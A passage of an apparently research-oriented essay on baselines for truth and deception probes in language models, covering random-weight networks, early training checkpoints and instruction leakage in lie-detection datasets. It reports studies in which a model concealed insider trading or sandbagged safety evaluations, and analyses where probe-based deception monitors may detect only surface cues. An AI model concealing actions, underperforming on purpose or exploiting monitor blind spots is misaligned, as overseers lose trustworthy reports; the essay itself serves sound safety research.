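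Random layers can make combinations of words partly readable, but Marks found no sign of this to any useful degree in a shuffled LLaMA-2-13B, the only full-sized language model in these tests. Marks trained a probe to detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not", a combination with no obvious use. The probe was almost perfect on the trained model, but on the shuffled one it did no better than the 75% that a probe can reach by checking whether either word is present.

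A random transformer can do much more if someone adapts its inputs to it. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) took transformers with two random layers and trained only the embeddings and the output matrix, which turns the last activation into a prediction. With 1,024 numbers per activation, these networks scored 100% on four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, finding an item in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and judging whether a string of brackets balances.

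A probe cannot adjust the inputs in this way. Its closest match is a variant in which Zhong and Andreas also left the embeddings random and trained only the output matrix. Accuracy fell to 17.7% for finding the item and 27.3% for ten-digit addition. For addition modulo 199, the output matrix memorised nearly half of the training examples (47.9% correct) but did no better than guessing on the test examples (0.4% correct, against 1/199, or 0.5%, for guessing).

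This variant still reached 92.3% on brackets. Whether brackets balance depends only on the text itself, so a random network can preserve much of the information needed to tell. Simple cues such as the number of opening brackets probably account for much of the score, since a network with only 16 numbers per activation scored 87.3% once its embeddings were trained. An untrained baseline can therefore reflect more than a list of the words present, as long as the text contains the relevant information.

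### Why truth is out of reach

When a probe on a random network is trained on statements about other cities, its score for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" cannot depend on whether the statement is true. The truth of the statement depends on where Chicago is, not on the text, and the network's weights are drawn without any information about geography. If Chicago really were in Canada, the same weights would produce exactly the same activations for the sentence, and the probe would give it exactly the same score.

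The argument can be put in terms of probability. Let x be a test statement, y its label, D the training statements with their labels, and θ the random weights. For someone who knows no geography and has seen x and D, learning the weights as well changes nothing:

P(y | x, D, θ) = P(y | x, D).

The activations depend only on the text x and the random weights θ, so they add no information about the label y beyond what x provides. On average over random weights, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can beat the best guess possible from patterns in the texts and the training labels. This argument doesn't apply to a trained network, because its weights depend on a large body of text, and that text depends on facts such as where Chicago is.

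The argument assumes that the text does not state its own label, though some prompts do. It also assumes that the researcher does not try many sets of random weights and report the one with the best test score, because that choice would make the weights depend on the test labels. Shuffled weights are only approximately independent of the labels, since their values come from training, though it is hard to see how scrambled values could encode where any particular city is.

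The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a more realistic source of leakage. Developers derive it from real text, so it tends to keep common names as one token and split rare names into several. If the false statements in a dataset mention obscure places more often than the true ones, a random network will preserve the resulting difference in tokens. This is still a pattern in the text, but a researcher who compares only whole words could miss it.

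Marks and Tegmark constructed their city statements in a way that removes most such patterns. For each city they wrote one true statement and one false one, so the city's name alone does not predict the label. They chose each false country at random, with a probability equal to its share of the true statements. Large countries therefore appear often in both groups, so a statement that ends in "China" is not much more likely to be true than one that ends in "Canada".

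The balance is slightly off because a false statement about a Chinese city can't end in "China". Suppose 20 out of 100 cities are Chinese and every other country has only one or two. Then 20 true statements end in "China", but only about 16 false ones do, since those must be about the other 80 cities. A classifier that labels every "China" statement true and all others false would be right on about 104 of the 200 statements, or 52%.

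Apart from that small advantage, only the pairing of the two names distinguishes "Baghdad is in Iraq" from "Baghdad is in China". A probe on a random network could learn a pairing only by seeing it with its label, and by definition it has not seen the test statements. If neither statement about Baghdad is in the training set, the probe can only guess.

### A randomised Llama on statements about animals

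Bao and colleagues tested this prediction by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, another open model from Meta, with random ones. They recorded the layer 12 activations at the final token of statements such as "The giant anteater is a fish". They then trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements and tested them on the remaining 30%. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin.

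| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| MLP | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference of means | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| SVM | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The test set is too small to tell whether the 0.58 reflects a weak signal from the wording. The dataset has 164 statements, according to *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), a study of compressed language models that used the same data, so a 30% test set has about 49. The statements come from a larger set about animals, half of which are true according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), so the test set probably has about 25 statements with one label and 24 with the other.

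If a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)) = √(50 / 7,200) ≈ 0.083.

A score of 0.58 is therefore about one standard deviation above chance. A useless probe would score at least that high about 17% of the time, and at least one of four independent useless probes would do so about 52% of the time. The actual probability is lower because the four probes shared the same data, but the result is still unremarkable.

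A useless probe would have about a 1 in 60 trillion chance of ranking all 49 statements correctly, so luck is very unlikely to explain the perfect scores on the trained model. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes can't construct a truth direction by themselves and that the direction comes from pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. Their data clearly support the view that the trained weights supply something the random ones lack. It is less certain that this something is truth, because training also teaches a model that "anteater" and "mammal" tend to occur together.

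The experiment also can't establish that the floor on these statements is exactly 0.5. A 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.42 to 0.74, so the experiment could have missed a moderate wording cue. Distinguishing 0.58 from chance at the usual 5% level would require a test set of about 200 statements, more than the whole dataset contains.

### Why a shuffled network can score below chance

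Marks's shuffled LLaMA-2-13B provides a second test, with more data. Besides the probes for names and for "not", Marks trained one to detect whether each of about 3,000 statements was true. Half were negations of the other half, and Marks used 80% of the statements for training and 20% for testing. The truth probe failed on the shuffled network, as expected from the independence argument. Some accuracies on that network were below 50%, and other researchers asked how a sensible probe could do worse than chance.

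Part of the answer is that the probe has more than enough freedom to memorise its training set. Each activation in this model has 5,120 numbers, and the training set has about 2,400 statements. Fitting the labels exactly means finding weights w and a constant b such that

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every training statement i, where yᵢ is +1 for true and −1 for false. That is 2,400 equations with 5,121 unknowns. Unless some of the equations are redundant, there is a solution for any choice of labels, including random ones.

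If a network merely added up word vectors, many of the statements' activations would be redundant. The 3,000 statements cover only about 750 cities and a limited list of countries, so the sums would span fewer than 1,000 independent directions. Nonlinear layers add small components that differ between combinations of words, which can make all the activations independent. A probe can then reach 100% accuracy on the training set whatever the labels are. Wieting and Kiela quote Thomas Cover's 1965 principle that a nonlinear mapping into a high-dimensional space makes a complex pattern more likely to be linearly separable.

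A probe that memorises noise should score about 50% on independent test data, but it can score lower here because the dataset as a whole is balanced, so the test statements are not independent of the training statements. Marks's example was the word "India". Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If five true and three false ones land in the training set, the probe learns to associate "India" with truth. The two left for the test are both false, so the probe gets both wrong.

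A probe that relies on the word "India" never scores above 50%, whichever two of the ten statements are used for testing. There are 45 ways to choose the two. In 20 of them, both test statements have the same label, so the training set leans towards the opposite label and the probe gets both wrong. In the other 25, the training set is evenly divided and the probe gets one of the two right. Its average accuracy is 28%. The effect weakens as words become more frequent. With 100 statements about India, again evenly divided between true and false, and 20 of them in the test set, the average is about 42%.

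City names are rarer than country names, so they cause more problems. In Marks's data each city occurs in a true statement, a false statement, and the negation of each, so two of its four statements are true. If one true statement goes into the test set, the training set is left with one true and two false statements about that city, and anything the probe learns from the city's name favors the wrong label for the test statement.

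A score below 50% on an untrained network therefore reflects how the researcher split the data, not hidden knowledge in reverse. It also exaggerates the benefit of training. If a trained model scores 90% and the untrained one 40%, 10 of the 50 points between them come from the split. Putting all the statements about a city on the same side of the split removes the problem for city names, but not for countries. Drawing new test statements from a large pool removes it for both. Marks later repeated the probing on 10,000 texts with different labels to check that accuracies far below 50% don't arise in a larger dataset.

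### What one dataset and one layer leave open

Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 because, in the trained model, true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the spread within each group. There is no reason to expect that layer to be the best in a random network. Zhang and Bowman found that the first layer of an untrained LSTM gave 93.8% accuracy on parts of speech and the second 90.3%. A fair baseline for Llama-3.1-8B would be the untrained network's best score across all layers, with the layer chosen on separate data.

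The statements about animals are also an easy case for the claim that wording doesn't matter. They are short and follow a fixed template, and the training set has only about 115 of them, so a probe on random weights has little opportunity to learn which words go with which label. The same paper uses five other sets of statements, including 561 on assorted scientific facts that don't share a template. It reports no randomised results for these, and a probe on random weights could well score higher on them.

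The paper also doesn't report a randomised result for its tests of transfer, where the baseline might be far from 0.5. In one of these tests, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements, tested them on the negations of those statements, and counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By that standard, the probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B.

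A probe on a random network could have an AUROC close to zero on this test, so 0.5 is probably the wrong reference point. "The giant anteater is a fish" and "The giant anteater is not a fish" differ by one word but have opposite labels. A probe that has memorised the first will tend to give the second a similar score, and so rank the negated statements backwards. Word memorisation could therefore explain a failure on this test, but it can't easily explain a success.

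Neither experiment included any lies, because researchers wrote the statements from a template and both networks only processed them. When a lying model wrote the text, the independence argument still shows that a random network has no knowledge of the world, but it doesn't limit how much the network can gain from the style of the replies.

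## Early checkpoints: words become separable before facts are known

A probe on a trained model may outscore one on a random network merely because training gives related words similar vectors. An early checkpoint is a stricter baseline than random weights because it removes much of this advantage. After a few billion tokens of training, a model has learned which words are similar and which phrases are common, but it can complete few factual sentences correctly.

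At each training step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those predictions slightly better. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn first by asking them questions such as which of two countries is larger or which of two people was born earlier. For each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted the model's answers from how often each name had occurred in the training text so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values.

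In models with 163 million parameters, name frequency mattered most early in training, peaking at step 200 and declining by step 1,000. A preference for the first or last name in the question usually followed. The true values began to matter last, and only if the researchers had added enough worked comparisons to the training text.

The order was similar in OLMo-2, a family of open models released with their training text and many checkpoints. At the first available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of 18 kinds of question. Eight of those asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the answers can't explain the pattern. For the areas of countries, the true values became a better predictor than frequency only after about 400 billion tokens, and they never did in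 the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

A lie-detection probe could exploit this early learning. Suppose the false statements in a dataset tend to mention rarer country names. A probe on a random network has to learn each rare name separately. A model that has trained for a few hundred steps may already represent rarity, and a probe could then apply the cue to names absent from the probe's training data.

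### Truth and recall in Pythia

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) followed a truth probe through the training of Pythia-6.9B. They used CounterFact, which contains simple factual statements, such as which language a person speaks. Its false statements replace the right answer with a wrong one. Each input had four statements, and a linear probe had to classify the first three as all true or all false.

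At each checkpoint, the researchers also recorded how often the model's top prediction for the final word was correct. As a third measure, they took the entropy of the model's prediction, which rises as the model spreads probability over more words, and subtracted the entropy after true statements from the entropy after false ones.

| Step | Probe AUROC | Final words predicted correctly | Extra entropy after false statements |
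|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.0% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.467 | 0.6% | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.587 | 24.2% | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | 54.7% | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 0.754 | 65.5% | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 0.802 | 77.2% | 0.421 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.831 | 87.5% | 0.518 |

All three measures start to rise sharply between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The probe did no better than chance during the first 1,000 steps, despite whatever the model had learned about words by then, which suggests that the wording of these statements reveals little about whether they are true. The probe improved only once the model had begun to recall facts, as one would expect if the probe relied on facts. However, models also learn more about which words go together during those steps.

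The score of 0.383 at step 0 may come from how the researchers split the data, as with Marks's shuffled network. The gap is therefore better measured from 0.5, which makes it 0.331 rather than 0.448.

Small changes later in the curve probably mean little. The AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000, while recall rose slightly, and the AUROC was back at 0.831 by the end. The table has no error bars, so a difference of 0.05 between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be noise.

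### How a truth signal can form

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a network that only predicts text comes to separate true statements from false ones because false statements tend to occur together, so noticing one helps to predict what follows. They checked this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had classified events by whether they happened. Among events with a definite classification, 2.1% had not happened. For two events in the same article, the chance that neither had happened was 0.09%, about twice the 0.044% expected if the events were independent.

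The effect also appears in a full-sized model. Llama-3-8B assigned the correct final word of a sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower when the preceding statements were false than when they were true.

To show how a network could exploit this, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy model with a single layer. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its answer, a second subject and its answer, as in "Chicago, United States, Tokyo, Japan". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that checks the first answer knows whether to trust its memory for the second. If there are many possible answers, the check saves an average of

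H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of prediction error on the second answer. That is a full bit when half the examples are true. With ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiments, it is only 0.08 bits, yet the network still learned to make the check.

The simplest version of the model learns in stages.

1. The weights first store the facts. "Chicago" then adds a positive entry for "United States" to the activation, which serves as the network's prediction.
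2. The weights next learn to subtract whatever answer actually appears. If the text continues with "United States", that token adds a negative entry for "United States".
3. Attention adds the two contributions together. After a true pair they cancel. If "Canada" follows "Chicago", a positive entry for "United States" and a negative one for "Canada" are left over.
4. A similar contrast develops between subjects, because the weights learn to subtract the subject in the text and add the subject that the answer belongs to.

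At this point a linear probe still can't separate true pairs from false ones. Its score for a pair is the sum of a number for the subject and a number for the answer. The scores of "Chicago, United States" and "Tokyo, Japan" therefore have the same total as those of "Chicago, Japan" and "Tokyo, United States", so no threshold can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other. A linear probe can't compute XOR for the same reason.

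Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales each activation to a fixed length, supplies the missing nonlinearity. Suppose the entries that are always present have a total squared length of 2, and one of them is always 1. For a true pair, all other entries are zero, so normalization divides by √2 and turns the 1 into 0.71. For a false pair, four other entries have size 1, which raises the squared length to 6 and turns the same entry into 0.41. A linear probe can then detect falsehood from that entry alone.

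In a fuller version, the network also learned its embeddings and attention. With 512 subjects and 512 answers, it memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but the linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and did so abruptly. Between those points, a linear probe would have missed facts that were already in the weights. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a checkpoint lacks the facts.

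Pythia followed this pattern only loosely. Its probe score rose alongside recall rather than after it, perhaps because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts, as Ravfogel and colleagues suggest. They also found no evidence that layer normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows one way a truth direction can form, but real models may form one differently. In the toy setup, the "true" answer is the one that most often follows the subject. If most of a model's training text repeated the same misconception, this mechanism would flag the correction as false.

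### Single words and whole sentences

Probes on early checkpoints had few cues to use in the CounterFact statements. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a very different result with moral language, where single words predict the label. The study used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. It is unusually informative about the order in which cues become available to a probe, although it contains no lies.

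One dataset has 240 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A second has 200 pairs in which the differing words are milder and the moral sense is meant to depend on the rest of the sentence, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. Two more cover sentiment and grammar. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all tokens, trained a linear probe at each layer, and recorded when the average accuracy over the 16 layers first reached 0.70. A classifier that saw only the words provided the lexical floor.

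| Dataset | Lexical floor | Step at which the probe reached 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, single word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment, single word | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Moral, compositional | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The probe succeeds earlier on datasets where the words alone reveal more. Reblitz-Richardson therefore attributes the order of the four dates to the datasets' wording and does not base the case for compositional understanding on it.

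The single-word dataset also shows that the apparent benefit of training depends heavily on the baseline. The probe's accuracy at step 36,000 was 37 points higher than the 0.586 it reached at step 0, but only 10 points above the lexical floor. It was barely higher than at step 4,000, when accuracy was already about 0.94.

The step-0 score looks low, given that random networks usually preserve word identity well and a word classifier reaches 0.86 on this dataset. The training procedure may partly explain this. Every probe was trained for 50 passes over the data, regardless of the scale of the activations, and had only a few hundred sentences from which to learn the relevant words.

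The compositional dataset needs a harder test, because each pair still differs in a word or two that a classifier can memorise. At step 5,000 the average accuracy was 0.709, about eight points above the lexical floor but short of the paper's ten-point margin. Reblitz-Richardson therefore divided the pairs into four types, by whether the moral sense depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved, then trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth. The fourth type shares almost no distinguishing words with the others.

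In this transfer test, the probe's accuracy on the final model was 0.848, compared with 0.598 for the word classifier. The probe's accuracy was about 0.55 at step 0. It rose to 0.667 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, then stayed near that level.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral sense from context. The result rules out a probe that has only memorised particular words, but word similarity could explain part of it. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are favourable words, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unfavourable. A probe could learn that contrast from two types of sentence and apply it to a third without combining any words. A probe on the trained embeddings alone could test for this, unlike the word classifier, which has no access to such similarities. This explanation is less likely because the most informative layers were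 in the middle of the network, and because "hungry" against "wealthy" doesn't fit the contrast between favourable and unfavourable words.

The single-word result is more worrying for lie detection. If deceptive replies contain telltale words, a probe may perform nearly as well on a checkpoint from the first few thousand training steps as on the finished model.

### What is true and what sounds true

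Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were probably the first to probe for truth across a whole training run, in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They used 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained a linear probe for each of its 32 layers. One of their five datasets contained correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The others concerned toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness to typos. Probe accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. Results were similar for checkpoints of the first OLMo model.

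Qian and colleagues took this as a sign that models can distinguish these concepts early in pretraining. But the typo dataset followed roughly the same pattern, and its labels record only whether someone had randomly changed the case of some letters. An early rise followed by a plateau can therefore appear even when the label has nothing to do with meaning. The released checkpoints also begin some way into training, so Qian and colleagues had to repeat the start of the training run themselves to see the earliest changes for another part of the study.

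Early success on true and false statements could also reflect plausibility. The fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year sounds false, while many popular misconceptions sound true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 287 surprising truths and 277 items about misconceptions. The prompt first gave the model examples in which truth and plausibility agree, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then asked about a claim for which the two differ. The test compared the probabilities that the model gave to "True" and "False".

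Checkpoints of OLMo 3 switched back and forth between answering by truth and answering by plausibility, even after trillions of tokens, so their accuracy on this test did not climb steadily over the training run. Such switches can be abrupt. In a related test, the worked examples can lead the model to continue a number sequence instead of doing the sum. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on it after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks remained stable.

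A single further training step changed almost nothing, so these switches aren't a chance effect of the last update. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings on the number-sequence test without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited capacity, and that which one prevails depends on the text in each stretch of training.

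They measured answers, not activations, and a model's answers may follow plausibility while its activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. It is therefore unclear whether a truth probe would show similar swings. If it did, the gap between the trained model and the early checkpoint would depend on which late checkpoint the researcher used as the trained model, as well as on the choice of early one. Testing a few checkpoints close to each of the two would reveal this. So would adding surprising truths and common misconceptions to the probe's test set, since a probe that has learned plausibility should rate the misconceptions as truer than the surprising truths.

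### Choosing a checkpoint

Models learn about wording and about the world during overlapping periods of training, so no checkpoint is an ideal baseline that has learned everything about the first and nothing about the second. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo could already recall many frequently mentioned facts at its early checkpoints, the first of which came after 5,000 steps. Rarer facts take longer to learn. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that its models acquired facts in the first 20,000 steps, then kept learning some and forgetting others, and that the share of new facts was highest in the last 20,000 steps.

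A model may not learn even a single fact at one specific moment. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that a model can make an educated guess from related information, and prefers to describe recall as a gradual function of how often the fact has appeared in training. For example, a checkpoint might output that someone called Jean Dupont speaks French because of the name, without having learned anything about the person.

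A researcher can at least estimate how much the facts known to a checkpoint could contribute to a probe's score. Suppose the model knows a share r of the facts in a dataset of single statements, and the probe ranks the corresponding statements perfectly but guesses on the rest. A comparison between a true and a false statement is then a guess only if the model knows neither fact, so

AUROC = 1 − (1 − r)² / 2.

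If the model knows 5% of the facts, the AUROC is about 0.55. In the Pythia experiment, three statements come before the last, and knowing any one of them would be enough to identify the context, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − r)⁶ / 2. At step 1,000, recall is 0.6%, so the known facts could raise the AUROC only to about 0.52. At step 3,000, recall is 24.2%, so they could raise it to about 0.90, far above the observed 0.587.

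For this dataset, step 1,000 is a reasonable baseline but step 3,000 is not, because subtracting the score at that step might remove some of the signal the researcher wants to measure.

The calculation depends on a good estimate of r, and recall is easy to underestimate. According to *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), OLMo-7B had the correct name among its leading candidates fairly early in training but took longer to rank it first. A test that accepts only the top prediction misses this partial knowledge, which might be enough for a probe to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

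Recall also depends on the format of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts in six formats, including sentence completion, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true, over 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. In 47.9% of the cases they tested, the model could give a fact in one format but not in another that it had generally mastered. This is evidence against the idea that a model keeps each fact in one place. The ability to judge statements emerged late in training.

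Judging statements is the recall format closest to a truth probe's task, but used alone it could make an early checkpoint appear to lack facts that it can already supply in a completion. It is safer to report recall in both formats, measured on the same statements that the probe uses, because a checkpoint may get most capitals right but hardly any company headquarters.

Step numbers aren't comparable between models either. OLMo-2 1B processed about 2 million tokens per step and OLMo-7B about 4 million, so by step 1,000 OLMo-7B had seen about twice as much text. Model size also matters, as the comparison of countries showed.

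For these reasons, reporting the whole curve is better than picking one checkpoint and subtracting its score. The curve should start at step 0 and include several points in the first 5,000 steps, when most of the early change took place in both Pythia and OLMo-2 1B. It should appear beside the recall scores for the same checkpoints, with the lexical floor as a horizontal line. If a deception probe scored 0.55 at step 0, 0.85 at step 1,000 and 0.90 on the finished model, and recall at step 1,000 were 1%, word statistics would account for most of the probe's success. If the score instead stayed near 0.55 until recall began to climb, wording alone would be a much less convincing explanation.

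A second curve for transfer would show failures that the first one misses. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of the fully trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Only probes from the middle layers onwards handled both forms. An early checkpoint could produce the same pattern, and without the negated statements it would look as though the model had already learned to tell true from false.

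## When the label is written in the prompt

Probing a network with random weights can't reveal whether Chicago is in Canada, because nothing in the sentence depends on where Chicago is. In many deception datasets, however, the label follows from an instruction to be honest or to deceive, and the network processes that instruction as part of the text. Random weights preserve the identity of words, so a probe may only need to detect the word "deceptive". The untrained baseline was close to 0.5 for statements about animals, but it could be close to 1 on these datasets.

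### One reply after two instructions

The conference version of the Apollo Research paper mentioned earlier, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), compares two training sets for a deception probe. One set contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contains replies to simple role-playing scenarios.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reused the design with contrasting instructions. Half of the examples begin with "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other half replace "an honest person" with "a deceptive person". After the instruction, the researchers insert a simple factual statement as the model's reply, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, rather than having the model write one. They use the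 same statement after both instructions. They take the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, and train a logistic regression on them to predict which instruction the example contained.

A classifier given only the replies can do no better than chance, since each reply occurs equally often with both labels. One that is also given the prompt can be right every time by checking for a single word. Natarajan and colleagues explain that dropping the last five tokens keeps the probe from using the truth of the statement, so that it has to rely on the model's intent. But the probe could also use the instruction, because attention can carry information about the word "deceptive" to every token of the reply.

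Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on quite different material, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct either concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probes distinguished deceptive replies from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

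The comparison with ordinary chat helps estimate the false alarm rate, but it doesn't show much about what the probe detects. Ordinary chats differ from insider trading scenarios in subject as well as in honesty, so a probe that responded to any talk of concealment would also tell them apart. The AUROCs are better evidence because they measure how well the probe separates deceptive replies from honest ones in the same tests. Even in these tests, much of the answer may be available from the text. The sandbagging prompts explicitly asked for poor performance, and GPT-4o did about as well as the probe when it judged the transcripts alone.

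### What one random layer could achieve

No study appears to have tested a deception probe on a network with random weights. The nearest control, which Heidari and colleagues ran for a related probe, used random probe directions on trained models, so it can't show whether the words of a prompt explain the score. The figures below can give an idea of what to expect, but they are calculated from a simplified model of a single random layer rather than measured.

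Suppose the two prompts differ in one word, "honest" or "deceptive". (The change from "an" to "a" would make them easier to separate.) The probe takes the activation at position t = 40, inside the reply, and each activation has d = 8,192 numbers, as in Llama-3.3-70B. The calculation assumes that:

- every word has its own random vector of length 1;
- attention spreads evenly over all positions up to t, and multiplies each vector by a random matrix V that preserves its length;
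- the layer has no MLP and no normalization;
- all the other words vary independently from one example to the next;
- the probe finds the best direction.

The activation is then the reply token's own vector plus an average over the text so far:

h = eₜ + (1/t) · (Ve₁ + Ve₂ + … + Veₜ).

Changing the instruction word changes only one term in the average. Two random vectors of length 1 are about √2 apart, so the average activations of the two classes are √2/t apart. The other words create noise. In any one direction, the token's own vector contributes a variance of 1/d and the average contributes 1/(td). Measured in standard deviations, the distance between the classes is

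(√2/t) / √((1 + 1/t)/d) = (√(2d)/t) / √(1 + 1/t) ≈ 3.2.

Two bell curves this far apart give an AUROC of about 0.99. An untrained network could therefore match the best published scores for lie detection, as long as the test prompts contain the same two words as the training prompts.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. At position 400, or with an attention output ten times weaker, the separation falls to about 0.32 standard deviations and the AUROC to about 0.59. Averaging the activations over ten reply tokens, from position 40 to 49, raises the separation to about eight standard deviations, because the tokens' own vectors partly cancel. The AUROC also rises with width, reaching about 0.87 at position 40 with 2,048 numbers per activation, so a floor from a small model may be too low for a large one. A real network also has MLPs and dozens of layers, which could raise or lower the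 score.

The assumption that the probe finds the best direction is fairly safe, because the same statement follows both instructions. Subtracting one activation from the other removes everything except the effect of the instruction word, so a difference-of-means probe can recover the right direction from a single pair. If the honest and deceptive examples had unrelated replies, the same probe would reach only about 0.84 after training on 400 of each. Researchers pair the replies to remove irrelevant differences, but pairing also makes the instruction word easier to detect.

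### Why the score should not carry over

The random layer should be almost useless on scenarios without the instruction words. The probe's direction is V(e_deceptive − e_honest), and the vectors of all other words are nearly at right angles to it. If the honest and deceptive prompts in a new scenario differed in one unrelated word at the same distance, the classes would typically be 0.035 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, and the AUROC would be within about 0.01 of 0.5. If twenty words differed, the AUROC would still be within about 0.04 of 0.5. The random weights would determine whether it was above or below 0.5.

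Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple instructions and tested it on insider trading and sandbagging, so recognising the exact words of the training prompts is unlikely to explain its AUROCs above 0.96. But a trained network also represents which words are similar. If it represents an instruction to fail a test much as it represents an instruction to deceive, a probe that only detects instructions to deceive could still score well on sandbagging. A baseline with fully random weights can't rule this out. Random layers above trained embeddings, or an early checkpoint, would be a more demanding baseline.

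The random layer also shows why one result is hard to interpret. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the statements for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of the reply.

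A probe that responded only to the instruction would produce much the same pattern, because every statement appears with both labels and so can't help predict them. Two of the three datasets in this analysis also contain outright instructions to lie, which such a probe could detect. The result does suggest that the probes detect more than exact words, since a purely random network would score near 0.5 on new wording whatever the training instructions were. But it doesn't show whether they detect an intention to deceive or just the meaning of a request to deceive.

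### Cues that remain in the reply

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* includes something close to an untrained baseline for lies, though for a different purpose. Its simplest probe has no access to the model. It takes each token's share of the user's message and of the reply, and multiplies these shares by a random matrix. This is equivalent to giving every token a random vector of 128 numbers and averaging the vectors over the text, much as the random layer does.

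The lies in the training data came from system prompts that told the model to deceive, but the text features exclude those prompts. Without the trained model's activations, the probe still had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model, compared with about 0.99 when they were added. The replies themselves must therefore contain cues. In the two examples the paper prints, the honest reply about Bishkek contains "indeed" and the lie contains "actually".

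A full random network would probably do better than these text features, since it has thousands of numbers per activation and would also process the instruction. The comparison isn't exact, because the probe was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. But it suggests that most of the apparent success in detecting lies on this dataset doesn't require access to the model's internals.

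The prompt can also contain the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game in which the system prompt states the secret, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the secret perfectly from layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B onwards. The paper acknowledges that the probe may depend on a retained copy of the prompt. When the model had to infer the secret instead, the same kind of probe stayed at chance through layer 16. A network with random weights could retain a copy of a stated secret but couldn't infer an unstated one.

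### Lies with and without an instruction

If a probe depends on traces of an instruction, it should do worse on lies the model was not instructed to tell. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that detection was much worse on such lies. Their system uses a linear probe to decide which replies a more expensive and reliable judge should review before they become training data.

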